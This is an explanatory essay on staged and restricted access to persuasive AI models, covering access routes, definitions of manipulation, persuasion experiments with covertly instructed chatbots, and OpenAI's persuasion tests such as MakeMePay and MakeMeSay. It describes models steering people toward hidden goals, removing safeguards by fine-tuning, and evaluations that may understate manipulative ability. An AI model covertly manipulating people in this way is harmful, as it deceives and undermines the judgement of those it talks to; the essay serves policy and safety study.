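# Staged and restricted API access for AI models that can persuade or manipulate

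## Access routes, persuasion and the case for restriction

A company that has trained an AI model must decide how other people will get access to it. It can put the model in a consumer app, sell it to programmers for use in their own software, admit only customers it has checked, hold the model back for a few months, or never release it at all. The more cautious options are usually called restricted or staged access. The same options come up for other abilities, such as hacking or designing toxins, but persuasion is an awkward case because the ability is so ordinary. A model that can write persuasively for a doctor explaining a vaccine or a charity asking for money can do the same for a swindler after somebody's savings.

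### Routes to a model

Most people encounter language models, programs that write text in reply to text, through consumer products such as ChatGPT. The developer designs the app and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. The customer writes the system prompt, and the software can post or email the replies without anyone reading them first. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer chooses. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this "open-weight" model unsupervised.

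| Route | System prompt | Whom the developer can identify | Volume | Records and memory | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | Developer's, plus user preferences | The account holder | Developer's cap per account | Developer holds both | Not usually on offer |
| API | Customer's | The customer, seldom the customer's users | Developer's rate limits, generous enough for business software | Developer's logs; the customer's own store of past conversations | Only through a fine-tuning service |
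| Fine-tuning service | Customer's | The customer | As for the API | As for the API, plus the training examples | Customer picks examples, developer runs the training |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Nobody | Hardware is the only limit | None reach the developer | Open to anyone with the skill |

Control of the system prompt matters a good deal for persuasion. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. API customers have made no such promise, and OpenAI lets them steer the model's point of view within safety rules they cannot override. An API customer can therefore instruct the model to present a one-sided case to people who never see the instruction, whereas a ChatGPT user who asks for a one-sided case knows what she asked for.

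*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for dealing with models that turn out to be dangerous after release, describes paying users as easy for the developer to identify and users of a customer's application as harder, unless the customer checks them and shares the data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates developer, deployer, end user and fine-tuner because any of them may misbehave. An end user can spread requests over many false accounts, a deployer can lie about which model it runs, and a fine-tuner can train the safeguards away.

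Logs are of limited help in detecting misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring records of API use for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Approved customers can keep their content out of those records but must then police their own users. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing safety systems for these customers judged each exchange separately, while some serious misuse shows only across many exchanges. It previewed an automated system that looks for patterns across requests without letting staff read them. Judging exchanges separately is a particular problem with influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shift opinion, often through false identities, because any single post may look harmless.

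A developer can limit a model's memory of past conversations more easily in its own app than elsewhere. An API customer can save every conversation in its own database and feed the relevant parts back to the model, so a sales or propaganda bot can remember its target for months even if the developer offers no memory feature. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can even remove its built-in safeguards. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*).

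### Restriction and staging

A developer can restrict access by route, offering the model in its app but not through an API. It can restrict by customer, admitting only those whose identity and purpose it has checked (vetted access) or barring known abusers. It can restrict by purpose, for instance by allowing product descriptions and forbidding election messages. It can also restrict by function, keeping the model open to everyone but removing fine-tuning, bulk output or the option to copy a particular voice. A developer can combine any of these restrictions. *Deployment Corrections* has a similar list, with separate headings for limits on frequency of use and for shutting a model down. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which concerns cyber defence, counts rate limits and limits on long-term memory as controls on capability, and describes how a developer can lift them for a customer with a specific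 and justified need.

Staging restricts access by time, with the developer widening it in steps and making a decision at each one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version in which a few selected customers first use the model through a hosted API, where the developer can update or withdraw every copy at once. A wider public gets access later if monitoring finds nothing alarming. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, puts staged access on a single scale of six levels between "fully closed" and "fully open", alongside hosted apps, APIs and downloads. The scale is useful for comparing releases, but it blurs the difference between staging and restricting by customer. A staged release may end with everyone having API access, whereas a restriction by customer may last as long as the model does. "Not yet in the API" describes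 staging only if the developer plans to revisit the decision.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what people believe or do through communication, including by giving reasons they can examine and reject. Manipulation is influencing people by bypassing or undermining their reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting their fear. Deception is deliberately creating a false belief.

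Researchers at Google DeepMind have turned these ideas into working definitions for AI output. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the quality or autonomy of their decisions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Both teams distinguish harm in the process (tampering with a person's judgement) from harm in the outcome (leaving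 the person worse off). Manipulation always involves harm in the process but does not always lead to harm in the outcome.

A message might give a parent accurate figures for the risks of measles and of the measles vaccine, name the health agency behind them, and urge an appointment. This is rational persuasion, and the parent can check the figures and decline. It could still turn out badly, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of someone persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal when nobody knows about the child's allergy. Accuracy also doesn't fully settle whether a message is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate, knowing that patients agree to operations less often when they hear of a 10% death rate. Philosophers disagree about whether he manipulates them.

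Suppose an insurer's chatbot learns that a woman buried her father last week. Late one evening, after she has said she cannot sleep, it tells her that funerals are expensive and that her children will have to pay for hers. Both statements are true, so a developer reading the log would find no deception. But as El-Sayed and colleagues observe, exploiting someone's emotions need not give them a false belief, and it can still be manipulation. An appeal to emotion is not enough by itself, since graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs are not obviously manipulative, and grief is a fitting response to a death. The chatbot's message is manipulative because it relies on reaching her in a week when she is poorly placed to weigh the offer. A year later, the same words might be a fair sales pitch.

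The third case is a social media account that claims to belong to a local nurse and argues against a hospital closure. The arguments are sound and the figures correct, but the nurse does not exist and a paid campaign runs the account. The account deceives readers about who is speaking. It also manipulates them if they scrutinize the argument less because they believe a nurse is making it, since the false identity then undermines their reasoning. If the argument would have convinced them anonymously, the message combines honest reasons with a lie about their source. In both cases, the model may have had no part in the lie, because the campaign can ask it for a sound op-ed and add the nurse afterwards. The model's text is then identical to one that an honest citizen might have requested.

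No available definition of manipulation classifies every case correctly. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that the "bypassing reason" test correctly flags a model that guilt-trips people into donating, but misses other manipulation and wrongly condemns ordinary trust in what others tell us, which involves little conscious reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds nagging and peer pressure, which are done openly but which most people would still call manipulative, and describes philosophers who think the concept has no strict definition. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate persuasion in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame the client's body in the same session. If a developer bans "manipulation", its staff will therefore have to use judgement to apply the rule.

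### Structured access

If honest and dishonest users can produce messages that look the same, there is some reason to look at who is using the model and how. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach. The developer offers a controlled interaction with the model that prevents harmful use and stops users from escaping the limits by altering or copying the model. Limits on use can be technical, such as a filter, or procedural. To keep a model out of medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medicine from the training data or turn away customers who want to diagnose people. Neither measure works if users can retrain the model on their own computers, so the developer must also control modification.

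Shevlane's argument rests on the idea that a model is both information and a tool. Information is hard to share only in part. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code online and had full use of it. A developer that keeps a model on its own server can let people use it as a tool while monitoring how they use it, capping the number of requests, changing the rules and withdrawing access.

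Shevlane's early example of structured access is the API that OpenAI launched in June 2020 to offer its GPT-3 models. OpenAI (2020) opened it as a private trial for approved customers and uses, and promised to cut off access for spam, harassment, intentional deception and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The company considered applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt "especially susceptible to misuse". OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages the year before, as downloadable files. Shevlane does not count that release as structured access, partly because nothing stopped users from modifying the model.

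OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release. Sales would pay for its research, few outsiders could run such large models themselves, and an API would let the company respond to misuse. OpenAI listed money first, and an API is the normal way to sell a model to businesses, so a developer's choice to offer one is weak evidence of how worried it was about misuse.

An obvious objection to structured access is that it lets a company decide who may do what. Shevlane replies that open release lets each user act freely without giving anyone a say over how others act, and that wide availability may favour people who already have power. Selling handcuffs to the public, for example, would not give everyone the power of arrest. The comparison fits persuasion less well, since a small charity with no copywriter arguably gains more from a fluent model than a political party that employs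 dozens. Shevlane's stronger answer is that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes one such arrangement, with regulators in charge of the tiers.

### Four premises

Whether a developer ought to restrict a persuasive model is a further question. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The model's persuasive ability can cause serious harm.
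2. The withheld route adds harm beyond the routes left open.
3. The people denied access cannot get a near equivalent elsewhere at similar cost.
4. The harm avoided outweighs the benefits lost.

The word "serious" in premise 1 matters because a restriction burdens every customer. Manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, but so do many sales calls, and that wrong alone doesn't justify such a burden. Restriction has to be justified by lost money, damaged health, a distorted vote, or small harms repeated across a population. Well-written text alone causes none of these harms. A covert campaign also needs accounts that look authentic, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, and platforms can act against those accounts. Only the harm that remains after they do so counts towards the case for restriction.

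Premise 2 is a comparison between access routes. In 2025, OpenAI released its deep research tool in ChatGPT but withheld it from the API. Subscribers could still copy the tool's output and paste it anywhere, so withholding the API could prevent harm only if API access would have added something, such as volume, automation or a hidden system prompt.

Premise 3 concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. If a rival's API or an open-weight model offers similar capabilities, that added harm may be very small. It depends largely on who would seek a substitute. A state agency can fine-tune an open model, but a lone fraudster may not bother. Anderljung and Hazell, writing about toxins, think it is worth reducing the number of people able to do harm even when determined ones can build their own system. This reasoning applies to persuasion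 only if the people deterred would have done a good share of the damage.

For premise 4 the same authors supply some arithmetic. Nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders good use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they propose to judge a restriction by the product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

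A restriction prevents more harm than it destroys value if the product of its Value Ratio and Targetedness Ratio is above 1. Suppose a model has 10,000 good uses for every 10 misuses, and each misuse does 200 times as much harm as a good use does good, so the Value Ratio is 0.2. A rule that blocks 60% of the misuses and 6% of the good uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 10. The product is 2, so the rule is worth having. If the rule instead blocks 30% of the good uses, the product falls to 0.4 and the rule does more harm than good. Blunt restrictions risk blocking too many good uses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that confining a model to a small group of users also takes its harmless abilities away from everyone else.

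The argument needs all four premises. If the first is false, there is no harm to prevent. If the second is false, a misuser can use the app instead, and if the third is false, he can use a competitor's model. Someone who accepts these three can still reject the fourth, because preventing fraud may not justify blocking honest work as well. The premises can also hold for one access route or kind of misuser and fail for another. For example, a case for withholding an API from anonymous customers does not by itself justify withholding it from a hospital.

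## How persuasive AI models are and what makes them more so

The first premise in the case for restriction is that a model's persuasive ability can cause serious harm. For this to be true, a model must be able to change what people think or do, and the change must matter outside experiments. Researchers have plenty of evidence on the first condition but much less on the second.

### Changing opinions in conversation

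The largest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and several universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports on experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular side. The statements covered 707 issues. Chats lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could collect their fixed fee after two exchanges. A control group had no persuasive chat.

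The average effect was 9.4 points. Participants who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points, which would take someone from 40 (mildly opposed) to 55 (mildly in favour). Other participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. The chat was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's chats remained.

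AISI researchers have since compared AI models with skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), both tried to persuade strangers by text on ten British policy questions, and the strangers weren't told which they were talking to. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary recruits by 8.2. The debaters did not improve significantly after being coached using the AI that had beaten them. Canvassers normally work face to face, so the text format may have put them at a disadvantage. Still, a fraud ring or propaganda office that works by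 text no longer needs to find and train persuasive writers.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much several changes added to a model's effect on opinions.

| Change | Comparison | Added effect (points) | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger scale | Ten times the computing power in pre-training | 1.6 | Developer |
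| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | 3.5 | Developer |
| Choosing the best of many drafts | Open-weight models, with and without | 2.3 | Anyone with a scoring model who can request many replies |
| Choosing the best of many drafts | Commercial models, with and without | 0.6 | As above |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive chats | Open-weight models, with and without | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) | Fine-tuning customers and anyone with the weights |
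| Prompting for facts and evidence | Against a bare instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 | Whoever writes the system prompt |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | 0.4 | Whoever holds the information |

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Using ten times as much computing power for it made models only 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, could matter more. As far as outsiders can tell, the two versions of GPT-4o were the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. OpenAI's methods are not public, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

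The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive chats from the first experiment had no detectable benefit. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on 56,283 chats to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers count this method as post-training, although it only selects among the persuading model's drafts and doesn't change the model itself.

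The most effective of eight instructions tested in prompts was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than that simple instruction, including recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values.

Personal information added very little, no more than a point with any method. The researchers tried three: giving the model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, fine-tuning on chats that came with nine further facts, such as age and party, and using a reward model that took all of this into account.

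The most persuasive methods also led models to make more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The contest with the debaters tested more directly whether the claims matter. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per chat fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also made the chats slower and shorter, so this doesn't show that the drop in claims caused the result. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well their partner understood them, which suggests that information mattered more than rapport.

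When models made more claims, they also tended to make more errors. In the *Science* study, an automated fact-checker, whose scores closely tracked those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its accuracy to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

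The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the false claims may appear because models run out of reliable facts as they pack in more claims. Listeners rarely notice these false claims. In the debating experiments, the share of false claims in a chat had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied. Since Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, an operator who asks only for facts and evidence can still end up with a manipulative chatbot.

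### Efficacy and propensity

These experiments measured how much models influenced people, regardless of the tactics used. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they call its propensity. They call its effect on people its efficacy. A model that keeps trying to frighten people who ignore it has high propensity and low efficacy, while one that changes many minds with few such tactics has the reverse.

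Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or one between two food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In every chat the model had a covert goal, such as steering the participant towards the riskier fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of the chat participants. With the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Because the cards were also one-sided, comparing the two groups measures only how much more effect a chat had than the cards, which understates the chat's full effect.

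A second language model checked the tested model's replies in the policy chats for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had no such instructions.

The instruction to manipulate made the model use these tactics more often but did not consistently raise efficacy. On public policy, both chat groups changed their beliefs more often than the card readers, with no significant difference between the chat groups. In finance, the instruction strengthened the views of more people who already leaned the model's way, but had no significant effect on how many switched sides or staked their bonus on the investment. Health was the only topic on which it led more people to switch. There, the model without the instruction was worse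 than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. A developer therefore cannot infer efficacy from propensity, or vice versa.

The results for individual tactics were also mixed. In policy chats, people changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, a model might appeal to fear after gentler arguments have failed, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

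The efficacy score counts honest persuasion along with manipulation, so a high score is not by itself evidence of harm. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, because causing real losses would have been unethical. The model did best on finance and worst on health, although the health cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive and left the model less room to improve on them. Results differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries. A developer that tests its model only on British political opinions may therefore learn little about how well the model would sell investments in India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the study, adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

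### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after talking to an AI model, because people can change their answer on a survey without acting on it. The researchers, several of them from AISI, had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. They told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first experiment, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral topic, and they gave an average of 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely to sign.

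The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but the weakest of eight strategies for getting petition signatures, adding 16.2 points. The best, which let the model mix all the techniques, added 23.7. Effects on opinion and effects on signing showed no correlation across the different versions of the chat, though with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the analysis could have missed a moderate one. Another plausible reason for the difference is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A model that wins over few opponents may still be good at getting sympathisers to act.

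As part of its comparison with human experts, AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p, and the model increased it by 21.3p.

A model with no instruction to persuade may have much less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a human adviser, but neither changed how much they gave. The stakes were also much higher than £1, so the missing instruction may not be the only reason for the lack of effect.

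The effects in AISI's expert comparison faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after most of the chats about policy, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. This fading matters more for a campaign to change a country's mind on immigration, which needs lasting effects, than for fraud, which only has to work until the victim sends the money.

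### Attention in ordinary life

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part for pay. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models can persuade people under such conditions but calls this the "easy" part. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that getting people's attention is harder, and that this will limit what persuasive models can do for the foreseeable future. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is much smaller than the price of a chatbot's reply would suggest.

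Ben Tappin, who co-led the *Science* study, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually persuade more people than a very persuasive message with a typical audience.

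The results on actions and on durability answer part of Simon's objection. People who sign a petition under their own name or give away money are probably not just trying to please the researchers, and an effect still detectable months later is more than a passing mood. But these results are not evidence that the participants would have had the conversation without being paid.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a ChatGPT-like assistant with web search and a voice mode, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks, the assistant spent eight weeks arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.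 Other users had an ordinary assistant throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open chat moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the opinions had been votes on a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point (an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero) and the open chat by 21. The researchers paid users to have at least ten conversations a week, and partway through they added economic news and suggested questions to give the subject more chances to come up. It still never came up for 40% of the users whose assistant had the covert instruction.

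Low exposure explains only part of the result, because Velez and colleagues still found an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations after adjusting for it. The assistant's remarks on basic income were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat. Users also rated the assistant as more biased than the ordinary one, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

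The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers measured the effect of the open chat as soon as it ended, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the time their effect was measured. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open chat's. Instructing the model to push harder, or using one specially trained in persuasion, might have had a larger effect, but with a greater risk of detection.

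This is good evidence for Simon's view when a company quietly steers its own users on a political question. It is weaker evidence about people who choose the subject and approach the target, as swindlers and fundraisers do. They also need the target's attention, and most people will ignore them, but a fraud can be profitable with very few replies. None of these experiments measured how many people would answer such an approach. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that researchers have yet to study. In those settings, the user may already be talking to a chatbot every day.

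The first premise is therefore better supported for operators who can choose a subject and draw people into a conversation about it than for covert influence on a whole electorate. Even for those operators, the experiments involved petitions and very small donations. The same skill could plausibly cost people their savings, but no one has tested this directly.

### Which kinds of access matter most

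A developer that wants to limit a model's influence on opinions should focus more on who controls its instructions and training than on personal data. In the *Science* study, giving the model information about the listener increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, while adding one sentence to the system prompt could increase it by more than two points.

This ranking may not hold for every kind of harm. The models in that study had a few facts about each person, such as age and party. They had nothing as intimate as the insurer's chatbot had in the earlier example, where a woman had buried her father the week before. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Sandra Matz and others in which messages a model had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. There are reasons to keep intimate information away from a sales bot even if knowing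 someone's age and party does little to make a political argument more persuasive.

Developers would find it difficult to control system prompts by checking their wording. The most effective instruction for changing opinions was to supply facts and evidence, which a museum might well tell its chatbot to do. In DeepMind's policy experiments, a model given a covert goal and told not to deceive changed minds about as often as one told to manipulate. A filter that rejects requests for guilt-tripping or false urgency would catch only the second model's instructions. To judge the first model's instructions, a developer would have to know who set the goal and whether the listener is aware of it, which usually means knowing something about the customer.

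A customer of a fine-tuning service would probably begin by training the model on examples of persuasive chats, but this method had no detectable benefit. Choosing the best of many drafts did help, and it doesn't require changing the model that writes them. It does require a dozen or more drafts per reply, which software can easily request through an API but a person using an app can hardly manage by hand. The researchers also used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to build the reward model that chose the drafts. With commercial models, however, choosing among drafts added only 0.6 points, which is a weak reason to withhold an API.

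Capping the length and speed of responses would reduce persuasion more. Limiting models to about 50 words every minute and a half reduced their effect on opinions by 4.2 points, but that limit would make a model nearly useless for most honest customers. It might also do little to prevent harmful actions, since giving people more information did not lead to more signatures.

All these controls depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and have it write a dozen drafts per reply. Building a reward model to choose among them is harder, and took the researchers tens of thousands of chats with a record of how much each participant's opinion had changed. AISI does not share most of the transcripts from its debating experiments, partly because others could use them to train models to persuade.

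## How developers decide that a model is too persuasive

Since 2023, developers have mainly used capability thresholds to decide which models are persuasive enough to restrict. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to extra safeguards. The developer describes an ability that would make some serious harm possible, chooses tests that should give warning of it, and runs them before release. Staff then judge whether the model has reached the threshold. This method works only if the tests measure the ability accurately and the ability is a good guide to the risk of harm.

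### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four potentially catastrophic risks, along with hacking, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each risk had four levels.

| Level | Persuasive ability | What OpenAI could do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About that of very poor human writing | Release it |
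| Medium | About that of typical human writing, such as an ordinary news article | Release it |
| High | That of a "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests | Neither |

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report on its web research tool, shows how the company applied these levels. OpenAI based release decisions on the risk rating after safeguards, so it could still release a model with High ability if it judged that refusals, monitoring and other measures had reduced the risk to Medium.

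OpenAI chose certain test results as "indicators" of each level. When a model met or approached one, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group studied the data further and used its judgement, rather than a formula, to decide the rating. That judgement mattered a good deal for persuasion because the gap between Medium and High was so wide. A model could write more persuasively than nearly every newspaper columnist and still be nowhere near changing opinion across a country. The tests had to show where in that gap a model stood.

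### The three tests

The first test, ChangeMyView, compared models' replies with those of people on the Reddit forum of the same name. Users post an opinion, such as that guests should take their shoes off by default, and invite others to change their minds. OpenAI collected posts with persuasive human replies and had models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read each post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 such ratings to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one. Deep research and the other models tested all scored roughly 80% to 90%, which OpenAI describes as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. OpenAI would have considered a score above the 95th percentile far better than human.

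The raters were not the people who held the opinions, so they judged whether an argument looked persuasive, not whether it had changed their own minds. Each model also wrote only one reply, although OpenAI's definition of the risk covered interactive content. Conversations were more persuasive than single messages in the *Science* experiments, so a one-reply test misses much of a chatbot's ability to persuade.

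The percentile is also a poor measure of how much more persuasive a model is than people. Suppose every human reply scored 3 and every model reply scored 3.1. The model would reach the 100th percentile with a trivial advantage, and it would get the same percentile if its replies scored 5. The percentile can show that a model usually beats forum users, but it can't distinguish a model that is slightly more persuasive than they are from one that could sway an election.

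The second test, MakeMePay, is a simulated fraud. The model being tested plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays a target who has just received $100 and has instructions to use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model and recorded how often the con artist got a payment and what share of the available $100,000 it extracted. A model that got one dollar from every target would score 100% on the first measure and 1% on the second. Deep research got a payment in 36% of conversations.

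This test is closer to the harm that worries people, but the victim is a language model with imaginary money. Unlike a person, GPT-4o cannot lose real money, feel lonely or stop answering a stranger's messages. It may be easier to deceive than a person in some ways and harder in others, and the test does not show which. OpenAI also noted that safety training may weaken a model's manipulation in this game. A low score could therefore reflect reluctance rather than inability, and someone with access to fine-tuning might be able to train that reluctance away.

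In MakeMeSay, the third test, the model being tested tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate" or "exhausted", without saying it first or arousing suspicion. GPT-4o is then told about the game and tries to guess the codeword. If it guesses correctly, the tested model loses. OpenAI ran 32 conversations per codeword. Deep research won 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o did in the same role, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, won 62%.

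MakeMeSay measures how well a model can steer a conversation while hiding its purpose, a skill useful to a manipulator. But the speaker loses nothing by saying a word like "crate", whereas a fraudster has to overcome a victim's reluctance to part with money, and a propagandist has to overcome an existing belief. The game doesn't test whether a model can overcome that kind of resistance.

The tests also produced conflicting results about which models were dangerous. All the models scored within the same ten-point band on ChangeMyView, but o3-mini and deep research scored 38 points apart on MakeMeSay. The tests evidently measure different skills, and OpenAI had no published way of combining the results into one level.

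The Safety Advisory Group rated deep research Medium for persuasion. OpenAI based its explanation partly on the product rather than the model's ability. Deep research wrote impressive arguments, but it was slow, wordy and expensive to run, and OpenAI kept its usage limits low, so anyone running a mass campaign would probably prefer another tool. This is a sensible judgement about risk, and OpenAI kept deep research out of the API for similar reasons. However, the rating could go out of date without any change in the model, for instance if OpenAI raised the limits or cut the price.

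OpenAI added some safeguards even at the Medium level. It trained the model to refuse some political persuasion tasks and increased its monitoring and investigation of suspected influence operations. It also warned that its test results were a lower bound, because better prompts or further training might bring out more ability. Later experiments on people were consistent with this warning, since an instruction to use facts and evidence was enough to make models noticeably more persuasive.

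### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

OpenAI was already reconsidering its approach when it published the card in February 2025. It acknowledged that real-world risk depends on how someone personalises content, distributes it and presents it to people over time. The three tests measured none of these factors, nor did they measure the repeated exposure or emotional reliance often involved in the influence operations OpenAI had detected.

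OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025 rather than design better tests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. It would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

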